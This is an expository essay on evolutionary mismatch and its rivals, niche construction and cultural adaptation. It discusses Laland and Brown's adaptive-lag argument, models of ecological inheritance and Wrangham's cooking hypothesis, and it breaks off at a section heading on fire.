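# Niche construction and cultural adaptation as alternatives to evolutionary mismatch

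## The mismatch explanation and the objection to it

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that natural selection shaped in one environment causes harm in a new one. The textbook example is the human taste for sugar and fat. Sweet and fatty foods were rich in energy but rare, so human ancestors who craved them and ate them whenever they could were better fed. Food companies now sell these foods cheaply and in any quantity, but the craving has not changed, and many people eat enough to develop obesity or diabetes. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to allergies, short sight, chronic anxiety, loneliness and very low birth rates.

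The same facts also fit a second explanation, in which people set out to solve the problem of hunger. They took up farming, learned to cure and store meat, and eventually built supermarkets, which solved hunger so thoroughly that overeating became a problem. On this account, people created that problem just as early cities created their sewage problem, and it will be solved in the same way, when somebody invents something that works and others copy it. Laland and Brown (2006) made the general case for this view in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*. Both explanations include the craving and the supermarket, but they differ on what happens next.

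### Fitness, adaptation and lag

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that help their carriers leave more offspring then become more common over generations. Fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce, and an adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness. Fitness differs from health, because a disease that begins at seventy can ruin a person's last years without reducing how many descendants they leave. Selection therefore does very little to eliminate such a disease.

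Adaptive lag is the gap between what current conditions favour and what an organism's inherited traits or behaviour deliver. Selection takes generations, so any species in a changing environment will lag to some degree. Mismatch is slightly broader, because the harmful trait need never have been useful. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, give the example of birds on remote islands that have no fear of mammals. Fearlessness may once have helped the birds by freeing them to do other things, or it may have been a neutral trait that built up because nothing selected against it. In either case, it becomes disastrous once mammalian predators arrive.

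### Why minds might be slow to change

The mismatch view of the human mind owes most to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) set the field the goal of discovering the design of the mind, which raises the question of what conditions the mind was designed for. They call these conditions the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", a phrase they took from the psychiatrist John Bowlby (1969). Many readers have taken it to mean a time and a place. *Sense and Nonsense* (2002), an earlier book by Laland and Brown, reports that the phrase is usually taken to mean the world of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago.

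Cosmides and Tooby's own wording is more careful than that. In a 1987 chapter that Laland and Brown quote, they wrote that "the statistical features of ancestral environments" shaped human mental specialisations. The relevant features are those that recurred often enough, and for long enough, to affect selection. For the taste for sugar, the relevant feature is the scarcity of sweet things, and the savanna has little to do with it. Each trait therefore has its own ancestral environment. Lloyd and colleagues point out that for the human eye it was the outdoors, with its wide range of focal distances.

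Evolutionary psychologists' best argument for a large lag is that technology can transform daily life within one lifetime, while mental mechanisms evolve much more slowly. They hold that a mental mechanism is a complex adaptation that depends on many genes selected to work together, so a random change to one of them will usually make the mechanism work worse. Adapting the whole mechanism to a new purpose takes a long series of improvements, and each has to spread through the population before the next can build on it. Human ancestors hunted and gathered for about two million years, and the 12,000 years since farming began are 0.6% of that time. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, count only eight or nine generations since the Industrial Revolution began, and three since industrial growth accelerated in the mid-twentieth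 century.

Laland and Brown make four replies to the argument from complexity. First, the genetic basis of nearly all the proposed mechanisms is unknown. Second, there is little compelling evidence that these mechanisms are complex adaptations. Third, some of the traits that biologists have watched evolve quickly are elaborate and depend on many genes. Fourth, a small change in a gene, or in the stretches of DNA that switch it on, can greatly alter how a complex trait works. The last two replies seriously weaken the argument because they challenge its premise that complex traits evolve slowly. The first two are weaker than they look, because someone who doesn't know which genes underlie a mechanism also doesn't know that it can change fast.

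### Three ways to close the gap

Laland and Brown's positive case relies on niche construction, in which organisms change their own or each other's environments through their activities and choices. Beavers do this by building dams, and people do it through nearly all their activities. Biologists have modelled how such changes feed back on selection, but Laland and Brown's argument about lag depends on only three fairly simple claims.

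Laland and Brown begin with the claim that people build the world to suit themselves. Suppose a population lives where the weather swings between hot and cold. If people can't protect themselves from the weather, each swing selects for different bodies, and adaptation always lags somewhat behind. If they can put on clothes, light fires and find caves, the temperature at the skin barely changes, and selection has little to act on. This is called counteractive niche construction because it cancels a change in conditions, as refrigerators and air conditioning do today. A modern kitchen looks nothing like the savanna, but its makers designed it for human hands and mouths. Laland and Brown give the example of a cup, which is of little use to an animal without a dexterous limb that can reach its mouth.

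Some niche construction does create new problems, which Laland and Brown argue culture can reduce. When people crowded into towns, they exposed themselves to measles, smallpox and typhoid, which thrive in dense populations with poor sanitation. Laland and Brown accept that this was adaptive lag and that people had caused it. Many populations then devised or adopted drains, sewage works and water treatment, which reduced the lag without any change in human genes. Cultural responses of this kind are usually faster than genetic ones, because an idea can spread within a generation, but they are not always quick. London still had cholera outbreaks in 1832 and 1854, thousands of years after the first cities.

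When cultural change fails to correct a mismatch, natural selection changes genes. Kwa-speaking yam growers in West Africa cut clearings in the forest, mosquitoes bred in the water that collected there, and malaria increased. The sickle-cell variant of the haemoglobin gene then became more common, because a single copy protects against malaria. Neighbouring Kwa speakers who farm differently show no such increase. Laland and Brown count this as restored adaptiveness. That is true on average, but a child who inherits two copies has sickle-cell disease, and selection restored adaptiveness through deaths from malaria.

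Laland and Brown estimate that selection of typical strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. They cite a review of 63 studies, covering 62 species, in which the median selection gradient was 0.16, meaning that relative fitness rises by 16% when a trait rises by one standard deviation. The expected change per generation is the gradient multiplied by the trait's heritability (the share of its variation due to genetic differences), so their estimate implies a heritability of about a quarter and a shift of 0.04 standard deviations per generation. It also assumes that selection pushes steadily in one direction, which it often does not.

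Even if all this is granted, the objection is weaker for modern food. At 0.04 standard deviations per generation, genetic change would total about a third of a standard deviation over the eight or nine generations since the Industrial Revolution, and about an eighth over three generations. Populations could plausibly have adapted genetically to farming, but they have not had time to adapt genetically to supermarket food, so adaptation to recent changes would have to be almost entirely cultural.

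### What the two sides agree on

Laland and Brown accept as a truism that every organism experiences some lag. They expect some human behaviour to be maladaptive, such as destructive drug abuse. They also say that a lag remains in the human taste for salt, fat and sugar, though diet pills, other medication or genetic engineering might some day remove the lag. But they regard such cases as exceptions, and suspect that humans lag less than other primates do. Their main evidence is the growth of the human population since farming began.

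They object that the mismatch view portrays people as "passive products of past selection". This charge is unfair if "passive" means that mismatch theorists overlook people's role in creating the modern environment. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, say that mismatches may be unusually frequent in humans because human culture can change the environment so quickly and deeply. Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, observe that people, unlike other species, adapt the environment to themselves instead of adapting to it.

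The objection is stronger when it concerns how people respond to the harm. Mismatch explanations typically cover only how an old trait causes disease in a new environment. Laland and Brown also want an account of how people notice the harm and do something about it. The dispute is therefore about how large the gap between trait and environment is, how long it lasts and what closes it. These are matters of degree, and the answers may differ for typhoid and for doughnuts.

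### The mismatch case today

Longman and Shaw think the gap is large and perhaps growing. Their Environmental Mismatch Hypothesis holds that industrialisation has put human biology out of line with its habitat. Industry could do this by adding things that bodies handle badly, such as polluted air, traffic noise and light at night, and by removing things that bodies rely on, such as the soil and animal microbes that help to regulate the immune system. A few generations is too little time for selection to leave a strong genetic mark, so they look instead at reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function, reasoning that damage to any of these should lower fitness.

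Longman and Shaw collect broad but uneven evidence. People who walked for 50 to 55 minutes through a city centre did worse afterwards on attention and working memory than people who walked in a forest. Among 345,143 Dutch residents, those in less green neighbourhoods had more respiratory, intestinal and urinary infections. But a Chinese study found more tuberculosis and malaria in greener areas. Global sperm concentration fell by 51.6% between 1973 and 2018. Longman and Shaw associate this with rising air pollution, but the fact that both happened over the same period doesn't mean that one caused the other. A separate meta-analysis that links air pollution to poorer sperm is stronger evidence.

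The weak step in the argument is from function to fitness. Worse concentration after a walk downtown does not show that city life leaves people with fewer surviving children, and Longman and Shaw themselves ask for experiments that last days instead of minutes and that identify mechanisms. In AlphaGalileo's *Humans Are Evolved for Nature, Not Cities*, a press release on the paper, Shaw says longer-term genetic adaptation takes tens to hundreds of thousands of years. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example of adult milk digestion, which spread in thousands of years. Shaw also proposes in the release to protect natural spaces and design healthier cities, which amounts to counteractive niche construction.

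Yong and Kanazawa ask instead why technology produces so many mismatches and so few matches if people invent things to meet their needs. They define an evolutionary match as an environmental change that solves an adaptive problem people could not otherwise solve, without creating a new one. They give three reasons why matches do not last. The first is oversupply, in which a food system that can feed the people least able to feed themselves will overfeed everyone else. The second is hyperstimulation, in which a product triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in nature did, as junk food does. The third is hypostimulation, in which a convenience leaves some capacity unused, as when people drive instead of walking. Each new problem calls for another invention, which creates more problems, and the cycle never ends.

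This is a useful account of side effects, but it is much less convincing as an argument that matches are rare, because it defines a match as a technology that creates no new problems. A technology that saves a million lives but gives some of the survivors bad backs would not qualify. Yong and Kanazawa say that the severity of the harm does not matter, and they count modern medicine as a mismatch. They also exclude simple technologies such as mugs, which rules out Laland and Brown's example of a cup. One could accept everything they say about side effects and still believe, with Laland and Brown, that most inventions leave people better fitted to their surroundings than before.

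### What a mismatch claim has to show

Stories about the Stone Age are easy to make up, so the standard of evidence for mismatch claims matters. Lloyd and colleagues, who include the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober, reduce a mismatch claim to a trait (T), the ancestral environment in which it evolved (E1) and a new environment (E2). A claim is well supported when researchers have identified the population and the trait, shown that the trait is heritable, and established how it affected fitness in E1 and how it affects fitness in E2. They also need to explain, for both environments, how the trait works and why it evolved. A claim gets stronger as researchers establish more of these points.

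Their model case is aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels. The insects find water by its polarised reflection (T), which served them well over ponds (E1) but kills their offspring on panels (E2). Experimenters measured the reflections, gave insects a choice of surfaces, and found that the panels attracted them more than water did. White borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

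The evidence for mismatch is weaker for sugar and fat. The trait has to be the preference for them, since obesity results from several traits interacting with a particular diet. The preference clearly harms health in E2. It is reasonable to infer that it was advantageous in E1, but nobody has tested this as the experimenters tested the insects. Genetic evidence is scarce for mismatch diseases in general, and Lea and colleagues find only a handful of clear cases. One involves variants of the gene *APOL1*, which protect against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness in Africa and raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

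Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. Lloyd and colleagues include damage to well-being as well as fitness, so a disease of old age can qualify. Laland and Brown measure adaptiveness by reproduction, which such a disease hardly affects. Some of the disagreement about how much mismatch there is comes only from this difference in definition.

Whether short sight counts as a mismatch depends on what is measured. Lloyd and colleagues treat it as a mismatch because eyes that evolved outdoors now develop indoors, focused on near things. Laland and Brown treat it as a lag that culture has dealt with, because people who wear glasses lose little fitness. Both descriptions are correct, since glasses compensate for short sight but leave the eyes short-sighted. A flaw can last a very long time when something else compensates for it. RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon, evolved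 before the air contained much oxygen, which interferes with it. The enzyme changed little, and organisms evolved other traits to limit the damage.

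## How organisms change the selection that acts on them

Wearing glasses weakens selection against short sight. Earthworms, termites and beavers also change the selection that acts on them, and the mechanism is easier to see in them than in human culture.

### From activity to selection

The feedback has three steps. An organism changes its surroundings, the change alters which traits help the organisms living there, and a population evolves in response. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, count the first two steps as niche construction and treat the third as needing separate proof. They accept that, for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown the third step.

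Earthworms descend from freshwater worms and still have a freshwater worm's physiology after millions of years on land. They can live there because their tunnelling and casting make the soil hold water less tightly, which lets them absorb large amounts of it. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, an overview by supporters of the theory, describes the result as a simulated aquatic environment. The changes can last for many generations, so a young worm hatches into soil that its ancestors have already made habitable.

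A termite mound has a thick outer wall containing a maze of fine galleries, and experiments have shown that the temperature varies less inside the mound than outside. Larvae therefore develop in a narrow, suitable temperature range. The mound weakens selection for coping with heat and cold, but it also creates selection for maintaining and defending the mound, because the colony depends on it.

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in 1982 that a beaver's dam is an "extended phenotype", an adaptation that lies outside the body of the animal whose genes produce it. On this view, the feedback that matters is the dam's effect on the genes for building dams. Laland, Matthews and Feldman think this is incomplete, because a dam also turns a stream into a lake and changes the plants and nutrients around it, which alters selection on many traits unrelated to building, from beavers' social behaviour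 to their vulnerability to disease. They add that families of beavers may maintain a dam for decades, so later generations inherit the lake as well as the genes.

Ecological inheritance is the modified environment that one generation leaves to the next. Genes come only from parents, but every animal that lives by a dammed lake inherits the lake, whoever built the dam. Organisms can also change the selection that acts on them without leaving a modified environment behind. A spider's web needn't outlast the spider, but each generation builds webs, so selection steadily favours traits that suit life on a web.

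### Cancelling a change and starting one

Counteractive niche construction, which cancels a change in conditions, is common in other animals too. A wasp, for example, cools her nest with drops of water. Moving can have the same effect. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* describes *Anolis* lizards that seek warm places when it is cold, which partly counteracts selection for bodies that work better in the cold.

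If clothing, fire and shelter weakened the effect of climate on selection in human ancestors, fossils should show it. Mammals in warm climates tend to have smaller bodies and longer extremities than their relatives in cold ones. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) predicts that human ancestors followed this pattern less closely than other mammals did, and that later ancestors with better technology followed it less closely than earlier ones. The paper leaves it to others to test this.

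*What's new about niche construction theory?* summarises more direct evidence from a 2020 meta-analysis by Clark and colleagues. The meta-analysis found that selection from conditions that organisms regulate was consistently weaker and less variable than selection from conditions that change independently of them. We would expect this if organisms often cancel changes that would otherwise select on them, but it doesn't show that they cancel all such changes or that people do so unusually well.

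Inceptive niche construction introduces new conditions, as farming introduced starchy staples. It can change selection on bodies even when the behaviour involved is learned rather than fixed by genes. The Galápagos woodpecker finch learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine, which shifts selection towards a beak that can hold a tool and away from one that can peck wood. Clans of killer whales learn from their elders to hunt different prey, and their jaws and digestive systems have evolved to suit these diets.

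Counteractive construction tends to keep adaptive lag small, and inceptive construction can create it. One act can do both. A house keeps out the cold but also brings people, food and waste together, which helps infections spread.

Even successful protection can cause problems later. Laland and Brown accept that when culture shields people from selection, genes that would be harmful without the shield can become more common. But they argue that adaptiveness should be judged for the whole person, including any cultural aids, so a short-sighted person with glasses is not badly adapted. This is reasonable as long as glasses remain available, but a population that relies on a device will suffer if it loses it.

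### Two routes after a self-made harm

Laland and Brown distinguish two ways a population can respond when its own inventions have harmed it. In Route 1, people make a further cultural change. In Route 2, the harm lasts for generations and selection changes the population's genes.

Laland and Brown's example of Route 1 is sewerage in crowded towns. If such a repair works well enough, genes that protect against waterborne disease no longer give much advantage, so selection for them is weak. Without the repair, Laland and Brown expect the lag to persist, the population to crash or genetic evolution to follow.

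Route 2 starts when Route 1 fails. Route 1 can fail because no suitable technology exists, because people find it too expensive, or because they do not realise that their own activities are causing the harm. The West African yam growers had little chance of realising that the water in their clearings was spreading malaria, because nobody showed that mosquitoes carry the disease until the end of the nineteenth century. Selection still made the sickle-cell variant more common among them.

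Genetic repair can be much less complete than the phrase "restored adaptiveness" suggests. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria and two cause sickle-cell disease, so selection favours the variant when it is rare and opposes it when it is common. Suppose, for illustration, that malaria lowers the fitness of people without the variant by 10%, that sickle-cell disease lowers fitness by 90%, and that people with one copy lose nothing. The variant then settles at 10% of gene copies, and one child in a hundred is born with two. Average fitness rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, so genetic change recovers just a tenth of the fitness lost to malaria, whereas draining the water where mosquitoes breed would have recovered nearly all of it.

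Some genetic responses involve no such compromise, such as the spread of adult milk digestion among dairying peoples. Other species have also evolved solutions to problems they created. For example, sitting on webs exposes spiders to birds, and some spiders have evolved to build dummy spiders from silk and the remains of prey. Laland and Brown point out that such solutions took a long time and many deaths. They consider Route 1 by far the more likely response in humans.

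### What the models track

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (1996), modelled the feedback between two sets of genes, one that changes the environment and another whose value depends on that environment. Their 2001 model replaces the first set with a cultural practice that children learn from their parents. It follows three quantities:

- *x* is the share of people who follow the practice.
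- *R* is the amount of some resource in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *p* is the frequency of a gene variant called A, whose alternative is called a.

Earlier models of gene-culture coevolution generally left out the resource and made selection depend directly on how common the practice was. This works poorly for the yam growers because the standing water depends on rainfall as well as clearing, so two villages could farm the same way and still face different amounts of malaria.

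In the simpler version of the model, *R* is the average of *x* over the last *n* generations. In the fuller version, a practice that adds to the resource gives

R(t) = k₁R(t−1) + k₂x(t) + k₃

Here k₁ is the share of the resource that survives from the previous generation, k₂ measures what the practice adds, and k₃ is what arrives without human help, such as rain. If *x* stays constant, *R* settles at (k₃ + k₂x)/(1 − k₁). A durable resource can therefore build up to a high level even when each generation adds only a little.

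Each person's fitness has a fixed part and a part that depends on the resource, *R*. The second part is εR for people with two copies of A, ε(1 − R) for people with two copies of a, and ε√(R(1 − R)) for people with one of each, where ε sets how strongly the resource affects fitness. If ε is positive and nothing else affects the gene, selection favours A when *R* is above one half and a when it is below. Through *R*, the activities of people who died long ago affect which genes selection favours now.

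Evolution can continue after its original cause has gone, and biologists call this continued change "momentum". Suppose *n* is 10 and everyone has followed the practice for a long time, so *R* is 1. If everyone now stops, *R* falls by 0.1 per generation. Selection continues to favour A for four generations, disappears in the fifth and turns against A in the sixth.

Inertia is the reverse. If everyone adopts a practice that nobody followed before, *R* takes five generations to reach one half. Until then A keeps getting rarer, even though everyone already follows the practice that will eventually favour it. A therefore has to rise from a lower frequency once selection begins to favour it.

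Both delays are usually shorter when the practice is cultural, because a practice can spread through culture faster than a gene can spread through selection. But when a practice spreads slowly, Laland and colleagues found that A could fall below one copy in ten million before selection began to favour it. A small population might lose A altogether, which would close Route 2 until the variant arose again or arrived from elsewhere. Ecological inheritance can therefore prolong adaptive lag, a possibility to which Laland and Brown give little attention in their argument about humans.

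The model is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. It assumes an isolated population whose members mate at random and learn the practice only from their parents. Many of its worked cases set ε at 0.3, which can produce very strong selection, with a fitness of 1.3 for people with two copies of A and 1 for people with none. Laland and colleagues suggest connecting the model to real populations by checking whether rainfall and the extent of forest clearing together predict how common the sickle-cell variant is.

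### Repair against new change

Whether human niche construction leaves a large or a small lag depends on how fast people create new gaps and how fast they close them. The following model is an illustration and its numbers are invented. Let *G* be the size of the adaptive lag. Each generation, new changes add an amount *c* to the gap, while culture and genetic evolution together repair a share *r* of the gap that already exists:

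G(t+1) = (1 − r)G(t) + c

The gap stops growing when repair, rG, equals new change, *c*. It therefore settles at c/r.

| New change per generation (c) | Share repaired (r) | Gap after three generations, starting from zero | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 175 | 200 |

If the rate of change stays the same, better repair reduces the long-run gap from 100 to 2. But culture speeds up change as well as repair. If it makes both fifty times faster, the gap stays at 100, and if it makes change a hundred times faster but repair only fifty, the gap grows to 200. Mismatch theorists tend to stress how large the rate of change, *c*, has become, while Laland and Brown stress how large the rate of repair, *r*, is. The net effect of culture on the gap depends on both rates, so it is an empirical question.

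The first two rows also show why recent changes are hard to judge. After three generations the gaps are 2.97 and 1.75, which would be difficult to tell apart in practice, although the first is approaching 100 and the second only 2. Modest harm from a recent invention is therefore weak evidence that people are good at repairing that harm.

Real gaps are more complicated than this because each trait has its own *c* and *r*, and a repair can cause a new problem, so raising *r* may also raise *c*. Yong and Kanazawa's claim that each invention creates the need for another implies that raising *r* nearly always raises *c*.

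### The dispute over niche construction theory

Biologists agree that organisms change the selection acting on them, but disagree about whether this calls for a new theory. Darwin wrote a book about earthworms doing it. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) is a joint paper on the disagreement by Laland and four sceptics.

Both sides accept that standard evolutionary theory can account for the feedback. Biologists had studied cases of it for decades, such as predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. Laland also concedes that niche construction theory makes no prediction that standard theory could not make in principle. He replies that the predictions people actually make are what matter, and that thinking about ecological inheritance led researchers to discover the time lags. The sceptics answer that any new approach can produce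 new results if its supporters pick a neglected topic. Their logic is right, but a theory that gets people to study neglected topics is still useful.

The most heated disagreement is over whether niche construction is an "evolutionary process". Sceptics reserve the term for the four things that directly change gene frequencies: selection, mutation, migration and random drift. They see niche construction as similar to a change in climate, which can cause selection but is not an evolutionary process. Laland wants the term to include anything that systematically biases the direction or speed of evolution. Uller and Helanterä (2019), in *Niche Construction and Conceptual Change in Evolutionary Biology*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about causal independence. Earlier selection can explain what niche construction does if variation, inheritance and differences in fitness have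 largely separate causes, but it can't explain it completely if those causes are intertwined. This dispute doesn't affect estimates of how far human adaptation lags behind the environment.

A much more important question is whether niche construction tends to help the organisms that do it. The sceptics see no reason why it should, and point to parasites that compete to extract resources from a host and kill it sooner as a result. Laland replies that construction must help on average in the short term, since selection or learning would otherwise eliminate the behaviour. *Why is niche construction contentious?*, a set of answers to critics, adds the physical argument that organisms can stay alive only by doing work on their surroundings, and that random work would not keep them alive.

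That argument shows that organisms must meet their immediate needs, but not that they leave good conditions for their descendants. The parasites, for example, meet their needs until the host dies. Laland and Brown claim only that human construction typically brings immediate benefits, and they allow that environmental damage may eventually reduce human fitness. Their case therefore needs evidence that people repair the later harm.

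Another objection is that the concept covers too much. The archaeologist Robert Spengler complains that supporters have stretched it to include breathing, migration and even walking down the street. He adds that archaeologists who use the term often leave out the effect on evolution that made the idea distinctive. His test for a buzzword is to delete it and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. For example, the claim that earthworms "modified their environments by niche construction" means the same without the last three words.

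*Why is niche construction contentious?* replies that growth and natural selection are also universal, yet nobody thinks those concepts are useless. It proposes ignoring changes that have no ecological or evolutionary consequences. This is a fair answer to the charge that the concept is empty, but it requires researchers to demonstrate the consequences in each case. Spengler would set a similar requirement, that a whole population repeat a practice for long enough to produce a measurable change in that population.

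The scale of supporters' claims has also irritated critics. In *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) reviewed the 2003 book that set out the theory and called the book a work of advocacy, quoting its claim that niche construction "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". One more recent defence, *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (2022), offers new mathematics. In its models, individuals affect one another's traits through the environments they build, which can change the pace of evolution even when selection favours the same traits. The standard formula for heritability leaves out some of these effects. This is a better reply to the charge that the theory adds nothing than another argument about definitions would be.

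In *Dialectics that sweep away 'COWDUNG'*, Lala, Feldman and Odling-Smee (2025) argue that scientists construct scientific niches as well as physical ones, and that politics can bias research, including the debate over niche construction. (Lala was formerly Laland, and COWDUNG was Conrad Waddington's acronym for the conventional wisdom of the dominant group.) This may help to explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but it is no reason to think that either side is correct.

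### How harmful culture spreads

Laland's claim that selection or learning will eliminate harmful behaviour is weakest for culture. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two leading theorists of cultural evolution, argue that selection cannot always stop harmful cultural traits from spreading, because finding out whether information is any good takes time and can be dangerous. Laland and Brown call this argument compelling. Somebody who tested every food and remedy before using it would learn very slowly and might be poisoned. Copying other people is much faster and safer, and it provides a great deal of useful knowledge along with some harmful habits. A general readiness to copy can therefore be adaptive even though people copy some maladaptive behaviour.

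The 2001 model shows how strong this effect can be. In one case, people with a harmful habit have a fitness of 0.9, against 1.1 for everyone else, so they leave about 18% fewer surviving children. The habit still takes over the whole population, because three-quarters of children adopt it when only one parent has it. Outside the model, people also copy friends, teachers and celebrities, so a habit can spread even if the people who have it leave no children.

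Cultural transmission therefore spreads harmful habits by the same means as it spreads repairs, and repair depends largely on how easily people can see the damage. People can learn to avoid a food that makes them sick within an hour, or to prepare it differently. But if a food contributes to diabetes thirty years later, they may never discover the connection through ordinary experience, and Route 1 is likely to be much slower.

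## Cooking and the bodies that came to need it

Anyone who roasts a tough root can tell within minutes that it is easier to chew, so people readily learn and copy cooking. Cooking took far longer to change the human body. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that it shaped *Homo erectus*, the human ancestor with roughly modern body proportions that appeared about 1.9 million years ago. Researchers dispute whether cooking began that early, but there is good evidence that people today do badly without cooked food.

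### What heat and pounding do to food

Raw starch comes in tightly packed, partly crystalline granules that resist digestive enzymes. Heat and water break up this structure, a process called gelatinisation, so that enzymes can turn the starch into sugar. Starch that leaves the small intestine undigested feeds bacteria in the colon, and the body gets back only about half of its energy. Allowing for this loss, Carmody and Wrangham (2009) calculate in *Cooking and the Human Commitment to a High-quality Diet* that cooking makes starch 12% more digestible in oats and 35% more in green bananas.

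Heat also unfolds proteins, which exposes them to enzymes. The best measurement comes from patients whose small intestine emptied into an external pouch after surgery, which let researchers collect food before bacteria in the colon reached it. These patients digested 51% of the protein in raw egg and 91% of the protein in cooked egg. But the reactions that brown the surface of meat during cooking make some of its protein harder to digest.

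Heat softens plant foods by breaking down the pectin that holds their cells together. The wild tubers that Hadza foragers in Tanzania eat took 40 to 59% less work to fracture after light roasting. In meat, the muscle fibres begin to tighten and toughen above 40 °C, but the collagen around them turns to soft gelatin only at 60 to 70 °C. Wild game has a lot of collagen, so it needs long cooking or high heat.

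Softer food also takes less energy to digest. When researchers fed beef to pythons, cooking the meat lowered the energy used in digestion by 13%, grinding it by 12%, and both together by 23%. Pythons rebuild much of their gut for each meal, so the figures for people may be quite different. Cooking also kills bacteria such as *Salmonella*. Carmody and Wrangham estimate that if people ate meat at modern Western rates without cooking it, the resulting fevers would use up 8.4% of their resting energy each year. They accept that wild meat carries fewer germs than farmed meat, so their estimate is probably too high for foragers.

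### Feeding trials in mice

These effects should add up to more energy from each meal. Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham (2011) tested this in *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* by feeding adult male mice only sweet potato or lean beef for four days. Some mice got the food raw and others cooked, and the researchers also tried pounding it. The mice could eat as much as they liked, and running wheels recorded their exercise.

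Mice fed raw sweet potato lost 10 to 15% of their body weight, while mice fed cooked sweet potato kept theirs, the radio station KNAU (2011) reported. This was partly because the mice ate more of the cooked potato. All the mice fed beef lost weight, since lean meat alone is a poor diet. But Preston (2011), in *Make Mine Well-Done (with a Side of Calories)*, points out that mice fed cooked beef lost less, even though they ate less and exercised just as much. For both foods, cooking preserved body weight better than pounding did.

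The evidence that cooking increases the energy gained from food is weaker for meat than for tubers. In *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016), mice that ate similar amounts of raw and cooked meat for four days had similar changes in weight. A 40-day trial of raw and cooked steak in 24 young mice, described in *Cooking and the net energy value of meat*, also appeared to contradict the claim for meat. Laboratory cooking may also overstate the benefit, because meat cooked over an open fire drips fat. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) counts this loss as a drawback of roasting, but accepts that cooking releases more energy from plants.

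### Wrangham's hypothesis

*Homo erectus* had a bigger brain and body than earlier human ancestors, so it needed more energy, yet it had smaller teeth, weaker jaws and probably a smaller gut. People today have a similar combination of traits. Carmody and Wrangham calculate that, after adjusting for body size, male foragers use 44% more energy than male chimpanzees, and female foragers use 17% more than female chimpanzees. But people have smaller mouths, smaller chewing muscles and shorter intestines than chimpanzees do.

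Wrangham argues that cooking moved part of the work of chewing and digestion outside the body. Large molars gave little advantage once food was soft, nor did a large colon for fermenting fibre once the small intestine could absorb most of a meal. The extra energy could support a larger brain. Cooking would also have helped in open country. *The discovery of fire by humans* (2016) explains that ancestors who left the forest could no longer live on fruit through the dry season and would have needed roots and tubers, which are hard to digest raw.

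The most striking evidence for a change in diet is how little time people spend eating. Organ, Nunn and colleagues (2011), in *Phylogenetic Rate Shifts in Feeding Time During the Evolution of Homo*, worked out how feeding time varies with body mass in other primates, allowing for how closely the species are related. A primate of human size and ancestry should spend about 48% of its active day feeding, or nearly six hours of a twelve-hour day. People spend 4.7%, or about 34 minutes. The prediction has a wide 99% range, from 21 to 76%, but the human figure is far below it. Meat can't easily explain the gap, because the people in the sample ate mostly plants.

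Fossils don't directly record how long a species spent feeding, so Organ and colleagues studied molar size. They found that the molars of *Homo erectus*, Neanderthals and modern humans are much smaller than body size and ancestry predict, while those of the earlier *Homo habilis* are not. They also estimate that *Homo erectus* spent 6.1% of its day feeding. This estimate is weak evidence because the calculation uses the modern human feeding time as an input, which pulls the result for a close relative towards the modern value. The teeth are better evidence, but they only show that food had become easier to chew, and Organ and colleagues allow that people may have softened it without heat.

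### People who give up cooked food

If human bodies now depend on cooking, people who stop eating cooked food should run short of energy. In *Consequences of a long-term raw food diet on body weight and menstruation*, Koebnick, Strassner and colleagues (1999) surveyed 513 people who had eaten mostly raw food for an average of 3.7 years. Since starting the diet, the men had lost an average of 9.9 kg and the women 12 kg. A quarter of the women and 14.7% of the men were underweight. About 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating, and this was more common among those who ate over 90% of their food raw.

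Carmody and Wrangham add that about half the women of childbearing age on an entirely raw diet had stopped menstruating, and that meat-eaters in the survey fared no better than vegetarians or vegans. American figures also suggest the lack of cooking matters more than the lack of meat. Vegetarian women who ate cooked food had a median body mass index of 23.7, close to the 24.8 of women on ordinary mixed diets, but women on mostly raw vegetarian diets had a median of 20.1.

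The loss of periods is the most important of these findings because a woman who has stopped menstruating is usually not ovulating. The harm therefore extends to fertility, which few of the supposed mismatches of modern life have been shown to impair. Thinness, by contrast, can be harmless, and a body mass index of 20.1 is well within the healthy range.

The survey can't prove that raw food caused all of this, because it relied on questionnaires and people who choose a strict diet may also eat too little for other reasons. Most participants were not underweight. Semler (2008), in *Raw food diet*, likewise found that most of 73 long-term raw-food eaters had a normal weight. However, many participants in an earlier study had given up the diet by then, and the people who persist are presumably those it suits.

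But unlike any forager, these people could buy sweet fruit, oil and soft vegetables all year, and many used blenders and juicers. So many of them still lost weight and stopped menstruating that a group that depended on raw wild plants would probably do much worse. No known human population has lived without cooking.

### Using, controlling and making fire

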